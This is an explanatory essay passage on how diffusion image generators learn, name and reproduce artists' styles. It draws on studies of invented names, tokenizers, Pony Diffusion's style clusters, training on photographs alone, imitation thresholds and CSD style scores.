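The training data did have some effect on styles in general. Version 2.1, released in December 2022, drew various art styles much better than 2.0, and many old prompts worked again. The encoder can't explain that improvement because both versions used the same one, OpenCLIP. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) attributes the differences to more data, more training and a less restrictive filter. The filter for 2.0 had wrongly rejected many harmless pictures and greatly reduced the number of people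 in the data. The model card on Azure AI gives that filter's cut-off as a score of 0.1, which the developers call conservative.

However, Rutkowski's style was still missing from version 2.1. This would be expected if the encoder was the main obstacle for his name, but deliberate removal would have had the same result. On balance, the encoder is the better explanation because it offers a plausible mechanism and is supported by a statement from the company's founder, while the claim of removal is based on a headline and on scores that fit both explanations. The adult-content filter may have contributed by accident. The caption search and encoder comparison described earlier would settle the question.

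### Painters who never existed

Invented names provide a cleaner test, since no training picture can show a nonexistent painter's work. In the AI Weirdness post *My favorite nonexistent painter*, Janelle Shane describes trying such names in CLIP+VQGAN, an early method in which a program repeatedly adjusts a picture until CLIP rates it as a good match for the prompt. VQGAN, the part that draws, was not trained on captions and never receives the prompt, so any effect of a name must come from CLIP.

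Shane, like others, had noticed that adding an artist's name made the pictures look better. She made up the name Carmine Nottyors, asked for "Internet Infrastructure by Carmine Nottyors", and got a striking tangle of wires. "Cathedral of the giants" and "Sheep in Pasture" by the same name also had a distinct style. It differed from the style of Picov Andropov, another invented name, and from that of Toni Carmine Salerno, the real painter with the most similar name she could find. She wondered whether CLIP treated every unfamiliar name alike, but "Sheep in Pasture by Anonymous" looked clearly different.

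Shane judged a handful of pictures by eye. Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*. They generated pictures with the prompt "Artwork from" followed by a name, then had CLIP pick the best match from 73 labels, 70 of which contained the names. For 70 real artists, CLIP picked the right name 81.0 per cent of the time. For 70 names from a random name generator, it was right for six, or 8.6 per cent, while guessing would get about one right.

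Most random names thus left no trace that CLIP could recognise, though a few did. Those matches do not necessarily reflect style. A name that sounds Japanese may lead to Japanese subjects, and CLIP could then match the picture to the name by its subject alone. The generator's text encoder is also a CLIP model, so it probably shares some associations with the CLIP model used to match names to images.

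A frozen encoder always gives the same text the same embedding, so it is not surprising that an invented name has a repeatable effect. This does not explain why the effect looks like a coherent style, when one might expect a muddle.

### What pieces of words carry

Part of the explanation is how CLIP splits unfamiliar words. Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches its set size. An invented word is therefore split into pieces. For example, "Nottyors" might become "not", "ty" and "ors".

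Each token has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts whenever the token occurs in any word. A token found mainly in the names of plants or medicines will pick up some of their associations. The encoder's layers then combine the tokens with each other and with the surrounding words, so "by" probably helps to mark an unfamiliar string as an artist's name. "Carmine" is both an Italian first name and a deep red pigment, and either meaning could affect an image generated from a prompt containing "by Carmine Nottyors".

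Fraser's *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (February 2026) describes a test of this idea with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A *phonestheme* is a cluster of sounds that recurs in words with related meanings, such as gl- in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter" or sn- in "snout", "sniff" and "sneeze". Fraser combined such beginnings with middles like -udge- and endings like -oid to make 200 words that aren't in an English dictionary. For comparison, he used random pronounceable strings, strings of consonants and four words that he expected to work. He generated 16 pictures for each, 5,664 in all, with the prompt "a" followed by the word.

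He measured consistency by *purity*:

purity of a word = (number of its pictures whose nearest neighbour shows the same word) / 16

A picture's nearest neighbour is the other picture in the experiment most similar to it, as measured by CLIP embeddings. A purity of 1 means that every picture's nearest neighbour was generated from the same word. If the word had no effect, purity would be about 0.003, because only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures share a given picture's word.

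| Group | Words | Examples | Mean purity | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | 200 | snudgeoid, crashax | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Random but pronounceable | 100 | diwoz, ramum | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Consonants only | 50 | nkblq, rjrv | 0.141 | 0 |
| Expected to work | 4 | goblin, mushroom | 0.672 | 0.688 |

The gap between 0.371 and 0.209 is statistically clear, with a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the scores' standard deviation) of 0.55, which counts as a medium effect. If the scores followed bell curves, a word built from sound clusters would score higher than a random string about 65 per cent of the time. The random pronounceable strings did not differ significantly from the consonants, so being easy to say apparently wasn't enough to raise the score. Even the consonants averaged far above 0.003, which agrees with Shane's impression that almost any string can have some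 repeatable effect.

Fraser attributes the difference to sound, but CLIP receives spelling. His invented words contain pieces of real words, while strings like "diwoz" mostly don't, so the test can't separate the effect of a letter cluster's sound from that of its familiarity as text. Pairs of words that sound alike but split into different tokens would be more informative. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) uses a specially trained encoder to account for pronunciation, placing an invented word near real words that sound similar.

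The individual successes are weaker than the group result. Seven of the 200 words reached a purity of 1. Fraser discarded four because they had an outside meaning, including "skogum", which gave forests (*skog* is Swedish for forest), "crashor", which contains "crash", and "groomus", which contains "groom". But he kept "crashax", which gave dune buggies, and "broomix", which gave cartoon characters in the style of Asterix, although they contain "crash" and "broom". If he had discarded these too, only "snudgeoid" would remain. It gave robot-like figures, as the ending of "android" and "humanoid" might suggest. One string of consonants, "wtxmtb", also had a perfect score, which Fraser attributes to an accident of the tokenizer.

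His explanations of single endings need similar caution. He calls -ix arguably the strongest cluster in the data because of the Asterix-like pictures, but -ix words had the lowest average purity of any ending, at 0.295. The highest was 0.452, for -ling.

The experiment grew out of "Crungus", a nonsense word that became famous online in 2022. Fraser says it produced the same distinctive creature in different models and from different starting noises, although no training dataset contained the word. He gives no source for the word's absence, which would be very hard to establish, particularly when some of the datasets are secret. He attributes the creature to the combined associations of the word's parts: cr- as in "crash" and "crush", -ung- as in "grungy", "fungus" and "dungeon", and -us as in the Latin names of species.

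Cr- had the highest average purity of the ten beginnings, 0.473, and -us was among the best endings, so the results fit his explanation. "Crungus", the most famous invented word, was one of the four words expected to work, but only "mushroom" among them reached a purity of 1. "Crungus" was also less consistent than "snudgeoid" in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### New styles or mixtures

If an unfamiliar word gets its associations from familiar pieces, the pictures may just mix things the model has already learned. Matsuhira and colleagues tested how readily Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes such mixtures. They took 1,000 random pairs of English nouns, averaged the embeddings of each pair in varying proportions and generated ten pictures from each average. A pair counted as blended if at least two of the ten pictures showed both things. The model blended 62 per cent of the pairs with equal proportions,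 and 39 per cent over all proportions.

Some of the blends put two things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave. Others merged them, such as the armoured spider produced from "armour" and "spider". So the image network can draw a sensible picture from an embedding that lies between those of two ordinary prompts. If the embedding of "Carmine Nottyors" lies among those of painters' names, a mixture of the painters' styles is a natural result, even though the embedding is unlikely to be an exact average of two of them.

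The essayist Gwern argues in *Style-Aware Generative Models* that generators can produce nearly any style but cannot invent one. Their internal representations can reproduce almost any picture, so in that sense every possible style is already available. But in his view a style includes more than a look: it also has a name, techniques, rivalries, institutions, and artists and audiences who take it up at a certain time. Generators treat pictures as collages of separate elements to recombine, and people later pick out and name some of the combinations.

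Gwern allows one exception, the "Shrimp Jesus" pictures that he traces to DALL-E 3. He thinks this style arose by accident, when tuning on human preferences went wrong and made the model's output too uniform. In his view, people recognised it as a style only in retrospect. The model could produce the style but not a response to it once people grew bored.

His argument depends partly on what "style" means. By his definition, Carmine Nottyors has no style, however original the paintings look, because she has no contemporaries, followers or critics. In the narrower sense used so far, style is how a picture is made, and hers could still be new if it combines features in a recognisable way that no human painter has used. Most human styles also draw on earlier ones, so a mixture can be new. Shane compared her with only one real painter, who has a similar name, and that is far too few to show whether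 her style is new. A proper test would search the training pictures for close matches in style.

### A preference passed on through numbers

None of the evidence on Rutkowski comes from replacing only the encoder. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, November 2026) did this for other associations. It studied *subliminal learning*, a known effect in language models in which one model acquires a trait from another by training on data that seem unrelated to the trait.

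They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love cats and then had it continue lists of random two-digit numbers. After they discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers, 100,000 examples remained. They trained a "student", a copy of the same original model with a LoRA, on these numbers alone. The original model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is also the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1, so they could replace the encoder with the student and leave the image network unchanged.

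The generator then drew the teacher's favourite animal more often. The share of cats rose by 8.9 percentage points with the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of owls by 7.9 points with "A creature of the night", and the share of leopards by 9.4 points with "A spotted animal". The effects are modest and the margins wide (3.7 to 14.6 points for the cats), but only the encoder differed, and the student had learned nothing about cats from captions or pictures.

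Students learned the topic of cats more than the teacher's preference. Cats appeared more often even when the teacher hated them, by 7.8 points for prompts about a loved animal and 15.1 points for prompts about a hated one. When the teacher loved cats, the increases were 16.5 and 25.2 points.

When the teacher preferred a colour or an art style, the students' pictures hardly changed, with the preferred colour gaining 0.6 points and the preferred style 0.8. The students' internal representations of unrelated pictures still shifted towards the preferred colour or style.

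Amjith and colleagues attribute the difference to how the change is spread over the prompt. Training on the numbers adds roughly the same small shift to every token. To see what such a shift can do, they measured how the original encoder's output changes when a prompt names a feature, as in "A crimson dress" compared with "A dress". They then added this change to the plain prompt, either on every token or on only one. Adding it to every token was enough to produce a cat or an owl. Colour appeared reliably only when the change was concentrated on the noun, such as "dress", and style only when it was concentrated on the word "picture". Spread evenly, the same change produced little of the colour and only part of the style.

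This bears on artists' names, although the team didn't test any. A slight bias throughout an encoder would probably not make every picture look like a Rutkowski, but his name in a prompt adds tokens and can change the embeddings around "painting" or "picture" far more. The absence of style preferences in the pictures is therefore not evidence against the view that OpenAI's encoder supplied his style.

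An encoder can also contain an association that doesn't show up in the pictures made with it. The team compared the changes in each student's weights with the directions that represent 12,688 English words inside the original model. For all 30 students trained on an animal or a colour, the name of the trait was among the ten best matches, even though the colours had barely appeared in any picture.

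## Artist styles learned without artist names

The dispute over Rutkowski was about his name no longer working in prompts. Some developers have gone further and deliberately kept artists' names out of their training captions. Others lose the names as a side effect of using machine-written captions. Either way, the artists' pictures may stay in the training data, so a model can still learn how they paint, but users have no obvious word for requesting the style.

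### Learning a style and learning its name

An image network can learn a style that no caption mentions. A style is a pattern that recurs across pictures, so if an illustrator gives every shadow a violet edge and always uses the same grainy paper, the network can learn from the pictures alone that the two go together. If the captions include the illustrator's name, the network also learns to link that pattern to a word users can later type.

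*AI-Experiment* (2026), an augmented-reality art project, taught a diffusion model one artist's style from a small set of pictures without captions. The team fine-tuned the model (continued its training) with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a particular object or person. DreamBooth normally includes a second loss that preserves the model's earlier abilities, but the team dropped it because it pulled the pictures back towards the original style. They also raised the maximum number of training steps from 800 to 10,000. The model lost its ability to follow prompts, and the artist's style became its default for everything. The team welcomed this default style but did not measure how close the imitation was.

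A model trained on many artists can produce an unnamed style when something else in the prompt is typical of it. Suppose an illustrator whom no caption mentions made 1,000 of a million training pictures, or 0.1 per cent, but 40 per cent of those captioned "a fox in snow". Under the idealised guidance rule from the section on defaults, with a strength of 2, the illustrator's style gets a weight of 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.001) = 160. All other styles combined get 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.999) ≈ 0.36. About 99.8 per cent of the foxes would then come out in the illustrator's style. A user would have no direct way to request that style for another subject, such as a submarine.

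### Captions written by machines

How many artist names remain in the training captions depends on how developers mix old captions with new ones. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) contrasts its approach with that of the model PixArt-α, whose developers replaced every original caption with a long machine-written one. The paper's team kept the alt-text half the time and otherwise picked one of five machine-written captions at random, so any names in the alt-text still reached their model.

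A captioning model receives the picture but not the web page around it, and its caption may leave out the name of a famous subject or of the artist. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives an example from CommonCanvas, a group of generators trained on Creative Commons pictures with machine-written captions. The captioning model described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears. Given that description, CommonCanvas generated a dog that matched the words but did not look like Snoopy.

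Conversely, a name that works in a prompt is weak evidence that the artist's pictures were in the training data. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which presents a dataset of copyright-free pictures, raises the concern that its captioning model would credit an old painting to a living artist with a similar style. A generator trained on such captions could respond consistently to the living artist's name without having been trained on any of that artist's work. To reduce this "style leakage", the researchers checked the captions against a list of artists from the image generator Midjourney and deleted the names of all those still living after 1954.

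### Pony Diffusion version 6

Pony Diffusion is a family of open models for drawing characters, at first mainly from the cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to the developer's page *Pony Diffusion V6*, version 6 is SDXL fine-tuned on about 2.6 million pictures, in roughly equal parts anime, cartoons, ponies and "furry" art (animals with human traits). Every picture had tags (short keywords), and about half also had detailed captions. The developer removed artists' names from all the tags and captions and let artists opt in or out.

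AstraliteHeart, the developer who founded PurpleSmartAI, explains in *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* that the decision was meant to encourage creativity instead of the copying of other people's styles. But AstraliteHeart also notes that an artist's tag raises the quality of a picture and steers it towards subjects the artist draws well, so the model lost the improvement that a well-known pony artist's name would have brought to its ponies.

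Version 6 sometimes draws pseudo-signatures even though the artists' names were removed. The developer attributes them to a training problem, and they are hard to get rid of even when the user tells the model to avoid them. A signature, like the Getty watermark, is part of the picture regardless of the caption.

Users of version 6 also reported that certain short, meaningless strings of letters produced consistent styles. AstraliteHeart's retrospective does not mention the strings, and says only that some unspecified "more advanced techniques" for managing style performed worse than expected. The cause is unknown. The developer may have replaced artists' names with codes before training, in which case each string would work as a name does. Or the strings may be fragments of other tags, such as characters' names or artists' names that the filter missed. The filter did make mistakes. In *Towards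 Pony Diffusion V7, going with the flow*, the developer reports updating it because it had mistaken some characters' names for artists' names and deleted them.

Chance could also account for some of the reports. Fraser found that even strings of consonants had some repeatable effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and users who try thousands of strings will remember the few that work. A useful test would be to enter the same strings in SDXL, which was not trained on Pony's captions. If the styles appeared there too, they would come from the base model. If they appeared only in version 6, a search of its captions would show whether any contained the strings and whose pictures those captions described.

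Leaving out the names also did little to stop people imitating particular artists. The fan news site Equestria Daily reported in *The AI Warnings Continue* (2024) that users were training LoRAs on 20 to 100 pictures by one pony artist and sharing them. Training a LoRA took between an hour and half a day on a gaming graphics card. AstraliteHeart saw the popularity of style LoRAs as proof that users needed better control over style.

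### Style clusters in version 7

Version 7 followed after a wait of about 18 months. It is based on a different model, AuraFlow, and its model card, *Pony V7*, gives the size of the training set as about 10 million pictures, selected from more than 30 million. (The developer's web page, also titled *Pony V7*, puts it at 8.5 million.) The captions again left out artists' names, but this time they contained a substitute. The developer calls it a "superartist", a tag that stands for a group of artists with similar styles. The *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* describes how the tags came about:

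1. The developer trained a vision transformer, a type of network that analyses pictures, to recognise which artist had made each one.
2. In learning this, the network came to represent each picture by a style embedding, which is similar for pictures in similar styles.
3. The developer computed this embedding for every training picture and sorted the pictures into 2,048 clusters.
4. The developer deleted clusters with too little diversity, which left about 1,800.
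5. Each picture's caption then gained the tag of the nearest remaining cluster, such as "style_cluster_430".
6. After training, a user can type the tag to request the cluster's style.

So the artists' identities entered the process one stage before the captions, by determining what the classifier treated as a difference in style. The classifier may also have learned to recognise some artists by their subjects, since an artist who always draws the same character is easy to identify without looking at the brushwork. Some clusters could therefore group pictures partly by content.

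The clusters do not correspond to individual artists, partly because a single artist's work varies so much. In the update on the classifier, the developer reported that most artists with more than a few dozen works had more than two main styles, plus several experimental ones. The developer also said that more work was needed to keep the clusters from closely resembling existing artists. The primer mentions that uniform clusters were deleted but gives no test of whether any of the remaining 1,800 reproduces one person's style.

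In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, the developer writes that the tags' effect is "still limited" because ordinary description can overpower them. For example, the word "portrait" makes the model produce a photographic style however strongly the user asks for another one. A shortage of examples is an unlikely reason, because 10 million pictures in 1,800 clusters average about 5,600 per cluster.

The developer suspects that the text encoder, too little training and the data all contribute. Earlier Pony models used CLIP encoders and could often draw a character in anime style even if the training data had no examples of that character in that style. Version 7 uses T5 and is worse at such combinations. Chroma, a model derived from Flux, has a similar problem, which the developer sees as a sign that moving away from CLIP is partly responsible. The developer experimented with how T5 splits words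 and with more varied captions, but neither solved the problem. Extra encoders for style and quality helped only when added very early in training.

Another possible reason is that the captions were so detailed. Besides its cluster tag, the primer's sample caption specifies soft lighting from the top left, a semi-realistic digital illustration and a palette of pinks and blues. Beyond these details, the tag adds little that helps predict the picture, so training only weakly teaches the network what it means. The developer dropped the tags from some captions and kept only the content description or only the style description in others, but says this had a limited effect because the descriptions were still long.

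T5 also could not learn what the tags meant. It needed so much memory that the developer encoded the captions in advance, which kept the encoder frozen. An encoder may have already learned artists' names, but "style_cluster_430" and "style_cluster_431" are nearly the same text, and the image network had to learn the difference in style by itself.

The developer planned to teach version 7.1 what a style is through more varied captions, longer training and artificial copies of existing pictures in many styles. They conceded that the problem might be a fundamental limit of the architecture.

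### A model trained only on photographs

Both versions of Pony started from models already trained on other pictures, so they can't show how much exposure to art a model needs before it can learn a style. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska et al., NeurIPS, 2025) tested this by training a generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on photographs alone.

The team started with SA-1B, a collection of photographs with machine-written captions. They removed pictures whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "sculpture", then those that CLIP rated as similar to such words, which left 9.11 million. One team member looked through 10,000 of these and found 71 containing some kind of art, compared with 315 in a sample taken before filtering. At that rate, the full filtered dataset would still contain about 65,000. Most of the 71 showed sculptures, logos or installations; three showed drawings and none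 showed paintings. The team estimates that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on more than 191 million pictures of art.

The team trained the autoencoder and the image network from scratch. They chose BERT as the text encoder because CLIP could have brought in visual knowledge of art. BERT is a language model trained only on text, though that text may have included writing about Van Gogh.

They then taught the model the styles of 17 artists, including Van Gogh, Picasso and Lichtenstein, one at a time. Each style had its own LoRA, trained on between 9 and 50 paintings, with an average of 22. The captions described only what the paintings showed, followed by the phrase "in the style of sks art", in which "sks" is a meaningless string. The loss had two parts (in the notation of the first section):

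L = ‖ε̂′(zₜ, t, c\*) − ε‖² + w · ‖ε̂′(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

ε̂ is the original network and ε̂′ is the same network with the LoRA. The caption c describes the content, and c\* is that caption with the style phrase added. The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss, which trains the network to predict the painting when the phrase is present. The second penalises any change in the network's estimate when the phrase is absent. Together they associate the style with the phrase. On Somepalli and colleagues' measure of similarity to the artist's work, the pictures scored 0.14 with w = 0 and 0.29 with w = 50, the setting used in the main experiments.

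This explains why *AI-Experiment* had to drop its second loss. Without captions, that model had no signal for when to use the new style, so learning the style conflicted with keeping the old behaviour. In Blank Canvas, the phrase provides that signal. The experiment also shows that a meaningless string can function like an artist's name if training pairs it with the artist's pictures. Coded names could therefore explain Pony's strings, though this is no evidence that the developer used them.

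To judge the results, 42 people gave 2,242 responses. They saw three pictures by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures better matched that artist's style. The table gives the percentage who preferred Blank Canvas with its LoRA to each alternative, in two tasks.

| Alternative | Restyling an existing picture | New picture from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the artist's name | 65.8% | 76.2% |
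| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a LoRA for the artist | 52.6% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with StyleAligned | 34.8% | 31.5% |
| Blank Canvas with StyleAligned | 67.0% | – |

The comparison between the two LoRAs is the most informative because both models learned from examples of the artist's work and differed mainly in their earlier training data. Raters split almost evenly, so the millions of artworks in Stable Diffusion's training data gave it no clear advantage. The comparison with artist names is less fair because the team trained the LoRAs on paintings selected for their consistent style, while a name in Stable Diffusion reflects all the images captioned with it.

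Earlier exposure to art did help when the model received no further training. StyleAligned copies the style of a reference picture without changing the model's weights. For new pictures, it reached a similarity score of 0.47 on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on Blank Canvas, where LoRAs scored 0.34. Ren and colleagues also tried textual inversion, which searches for an embedding that makes an unchanged image network produce a given style. It produced Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion but not in Blank Canvas. The LoRA must therefore have added something that no prompt could have brought out of the model before.

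A model can therefore learn a recognisable style from about twenty works without earlier training on paintings. It presumably relies on what it learned from photographs about colour, light, shape and framing, though Ren and colleagues acknowledge that photographers make aesthetic choices too. The 17 artists all have distinctive styles, and subtler styles may be harder to learn. The team also trained a LoRA on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission. He said people who knew his art would think the generated pictures were his, but he found their composition weak.

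Ren and colleagues draw an uncomfortable conclusion for artists who want to opt out. If a few pictures are enough, keeping an artist's work out of the original training data won't prevent someone else from adding the style later. (Removing a style from a finished model is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

### How many pictures a model needs

Twenty works are far fewer than the 200 to 600 pictures that Verma and colleagues estimated for their "imitation threshold". *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma and colleagues, 2025), the final version of their study, widens the range to 200 to 700. The 2024 version gives separate figures for art, which are near or below the bottom of the range. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the thresholds were 112 pictures for classical artists and 198 for modern ones. For version 2.1, they were 185 and 241.

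The team took 400 artists in each group and generated 1,000 pictures per artist with prompts such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the name. They scored how closely these matched the artist's pictures in the training data. They then ranked the artists by their number of training pictures and estimated the threshold with an algorithm that found the first point where the average score jumped. An art expert rated pictures in 20 of the styles, and the ratings agreed with the estimated threshold in 95 per cent of cases.

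Verma and colleagues counted each artist's training pictures by searching the captions for the artist's name, then discarding pictures that did not resemble the artist's known work. This missed any painting whose caption didn't name the artist. To justify the method, they looked for the faces of ten celebrities in 100,000 random pictures from the training data. They considered the error small because even for Abraham Lincoln, the worst case, pictures that showed him but didn't name him in the caption made up only 0.051 per cent of the sample.

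However, the error is far larger than the threshold. In the full dataset, 0.051 per cent is 1.17 million pictures of Lincoln without his name. The team's figures for all ten celebrities add up to 120 pictures found by the program, and only six of these had captions with the right name. Some of the 120 may be false matches. Web pages may also name a painter more reliably than a person in a photograph, but the team did not run the same check for artists.

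Counts are also too low when pictures carry another version of an artist's name. Only 19 pictures carried Gustav Adolf Mossa's full name, but another 15,850 carried just "Mossa". Counting only the full name made him seem like an exception to the threshold, because Stable Diffusion imitated him.

The threshold is therefore best understood as the number of *named* pictures a model needs before the name reliably produces the style. Pictures without the name can still help the network learn the style, as they presumably did in Pony. The higher thresholds for version 2.1 fit this reading. Verma and colleagues attribute them mainly to its different text encoder, which would affect how easily the model links a name to a style. All five models in the version 1 series share an encoder, and their thresholds for politicians' faces were between 234 and 252, compared with 369 for version 2.1. But version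 2.1 was also trained on different data, so the encoder may not fully explain the difference.

The much smaller numbers for LoRAs are compatible with the threshold, because Verma and colleagues studied only the main training. Fine-tuning repeats a few pictures many times. Ren and colleagues trained each LoRA for 1,000 steps with five pictures per step, so each painting in a set of average size came up about 230 times. Repetition can partly make up for a lack of variety in the main training too. When Zeng and colleagues cut the number of different pictures from 88.1 million to 4.4 million and repeated each one more often, their model's benchmark scores fell only slightly. They did not test artists' styles, but repetition may also matter for learning those, and the threshold counts only different pictures.

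Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for generators whose training data are secret. Even with the data, they would find few artists by searching for names if machines had written the captions. They would have to identify each artist's work from the pictures.

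## Telling whose style a generated image shows

When captions leave out artists' names, as Pony's did, the only evidence that a model has learned someone's style is in the pictures. People are poor at judging which pictures share an artist. Somepalli and colleagues showed 30 volunteers a picture and asked which of four others was by the same artist. The volunteers did worse than all but one of the computer methods tested on the same task.

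Measurements can also mislead. The best-known measure of style can respond to what a picture shows instead of how it is made, and it can match a picture to a painter's close contemporary instead of the painter.

### Contrastive Style Descriptors

Somepalli and colleagues built that measure, Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), by further training CLIP's image network. They took 12 million LAION pictures with high aesthetic scores and searched the captions for artists, movements and materials that Stable Diffusion users often mention in prompts. Removing near-duplicates left 511,921 pictures with 3,840 different tags. A picture lacks any tag that its caption doesn't mention, so if one Monet's caption mentions only impressionism and another's gives only his name, the training treats them as different styles.

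Somepalli and colleagues trained the network to give similar embeddings to pictures that share a tag and dissimilar embeddings to pictures that don't. They also trained it to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture. Image networks often train on copies with changed colours or added blur, which teaches them to ignore those differences. Here they only resized, flipped and rotated the copies, so the training didn't teach the network to ignore palette or texture.

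But turning a picture of a cottage upside down doesn't change its subject, so the altered copies don't teach the network to ignore the subject. Pictures that share an artist's tag also often share a subject.

To score a generated picture x against an artist with works a₁ to aₙ, the team first averages the embeddings of the works, which gives the artist's *prototype* p:

p = [f(a₁) + … + f(aₙ)] / n

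score of x = cosine similarity of f(x) and p

Here f is the CSD network. In a test on 1,119 artists from the online collection WikiArt, the picture with the embedding most similar to a given picture's was by the same artist 64.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for ordinary CLIP and 0.09 per cent for guessing. Most mistakes were between artists of the same movement. CSD regularly confused Monet with Sisley and Loiseau, who also painted impressionist landscapes, and Picasso with his fellow cubist Braque.

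In their study of 96 artists, the team used this score to rate several pictures for each artist, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 made from the prompt "A painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name. The pictures for Georges Seurat and Leonid Afremov scored high, unlike those for Rutkowski. After looking through the pictures, the team hypothesized that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and that one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence.

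### Cottages and "The Kiss"

An artist's name in a prompt can introduce subjects as well as a style. When Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 only Gustav Klimt's name, it drew his painting "The Kiss" from every starting noise they tried. Andy Warhol's name always produced a version of his portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Given the prompt "A painting of a woman in the style of Thomas Kinkade", a painter known for cosy cottages, the model sometimes left out the woman and drew cottages, streams or gardens.

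An artist's usual subjects confound a style score. Kinkade's prototype is an average of pictures that mostly show the same few things, so a generated cottage may score well partly because it is a cottage. Suppose 60 per cent of the score depended on style and 40 per cent on subject. A cottage with half of Kinkade's style would score 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, while a woman painted entirely in his style would score 0.6. Klimt raises a different problem, because a near-copy of one famous painting is weak evidence that the model could apply his style to other subjects.

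Somepalli and colleagues also scored the 96 artists with prompts that asked for a woman. These scores correlated closely with those from the open prompts, which the team took as a sign that CSD measures style more than content. But the content is not held constant when a model generates a cottage instead of the requested woman, which weakens the argument.

Another of their tests suggests that the results depend a good deal on a picture's subject. For each generated picture, they looked up the most similar picture in their LAION collection and checked whether its caption named the right artist. It did for 24.5 per cent of pictures from open prompts, but for only 10.8 per cent when the prompt was for a woman, 6.4 per cent for a house and 4.9 per cent for a dog. These figures don't show whether the model imitates artists less well on unfamiliar subjects or whether part of the original match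 came from the subject.

The more closely an artist's own paintings resemble each other, the more the artist's score tended to fall when the prompt asked for a dog (correlation 0.57). Antoine Blanchard, who painted Paris streets, had one of the largest drops, while Picasso's score fell little.

### Recovering the name from the picture

A fairer test uses the same content for every artist. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1.95 million pictures covering 110 artists and four generators. They wrote 500 simple prompts, such as one for a picture of the ocean in an artist's style, and collected 1,000 complex ones from Midjourney users. They inserted different artists' names into the same prompts. The task is to identify, from the picture alone, which name the prompt contained.

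The table compares CSD with a network that the team trained on generated pictures. Artists are "seen" if they appeared in that network's training and "unseen" otherwise, though both methods had reference pictures for the unseen artists too.

| Generator and prompts | Seen, trained network | Seen, CSD | Unseen, trained network | Unseen, CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, simple | 74.9% | 66.4% | 75.5% | 84.6% |
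| SDXL, complex | 40.3% | 30.1% | 57.7% | 44.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, simple | 63.0% | 61.3% | 53.8% | 66.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, complex | 40.5% | 32.1% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| PixArt-Σ, simple | 40.8% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 35.3% |
| PixArt-Σ, complex | 12.6% | 9.4% | 14.9% | 8.8% |
| Midjourney, complex | 56.8% | 34.4% | 16.8% | 42.8% |

For the first three generators, random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time among the 100 seen artists and 10 per cent among the 10 unseen ones, which partly explains why unseen artists look easier in some of those rows. CSD's 8.8 per cent for unseen artists on PixArt-Σ is therefore no better than guessing. The Midjourney pictures came from a public collection with a different mix of artists, where guessing would be right 2.9 per cent of the time for seen artists and 1 per cent for unseen ones.

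Complex prompts are harder because their other words also affect how the picture looks, and prompts with several artists are harder still. The team scored results for several artists from 0 to 100 by how high the right names came in a ranked list of ten. With two seen artists, the trained network scored 77.6 on simple prompts and 45.1 on complex ones, and with three it scored 61.9 and 35.3. CSD scored 37.9 and 19.3 with two artists, and 25.0 and 13.2 with three. For unseen artists, the trained network scored between 48 and 63, but guessing would score 37 with two artists and 45 with three.

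A program can recover an artist's name from a generated picture that doesn't resemble the artist's real work, as long as the name has a consistent effect. It could probably learn to recognise "by Carmine Nottyors" in the same way. Su and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction between resemblance and consistency matters in practice. When they trained their network on real artworks alone, its accuracy on SDXL pictures for artists seen in training was 16.5 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent after training on generated pictures. Adding pictures from one generator to the training set did not help with pictures from another. The network had apparently learned how a name affects the pictures from particular generators.

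### Scores that favour the wrong artist

Many researchers now treat CSD's cosine similarity as an absolute grade for how faithfully a model imitates a style. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether real paintings would support that use. He collected 1,799 public-domain works by 91 artists and calculated a *discrimination gap* for each artist k:

gₖ = wₖ − cₖ

- wₖ is the median cosine similarity between pairs of the artist's own works.
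- cₖ is the median similarity between the artist's works and those of another artist, for whichever other artist makes it highest.

A negative gap means that an artist's works typically resemble another artist's more than they resemble each other. Isaac Levitan's landscapes have a median similarity of 0.289 among themselves and 0.319 with those of Ivan Shishkin, another Russian realist, so his gap is −0.030. Frochte found negative gaps for 23 of the 91 artists. Many were close to zero, and only those of Delacroix and Kawanabe Kyōsai stayed clearly negative when he resampled the works. The number of negative gaps was more stable, averaging about 22 across the resamples.

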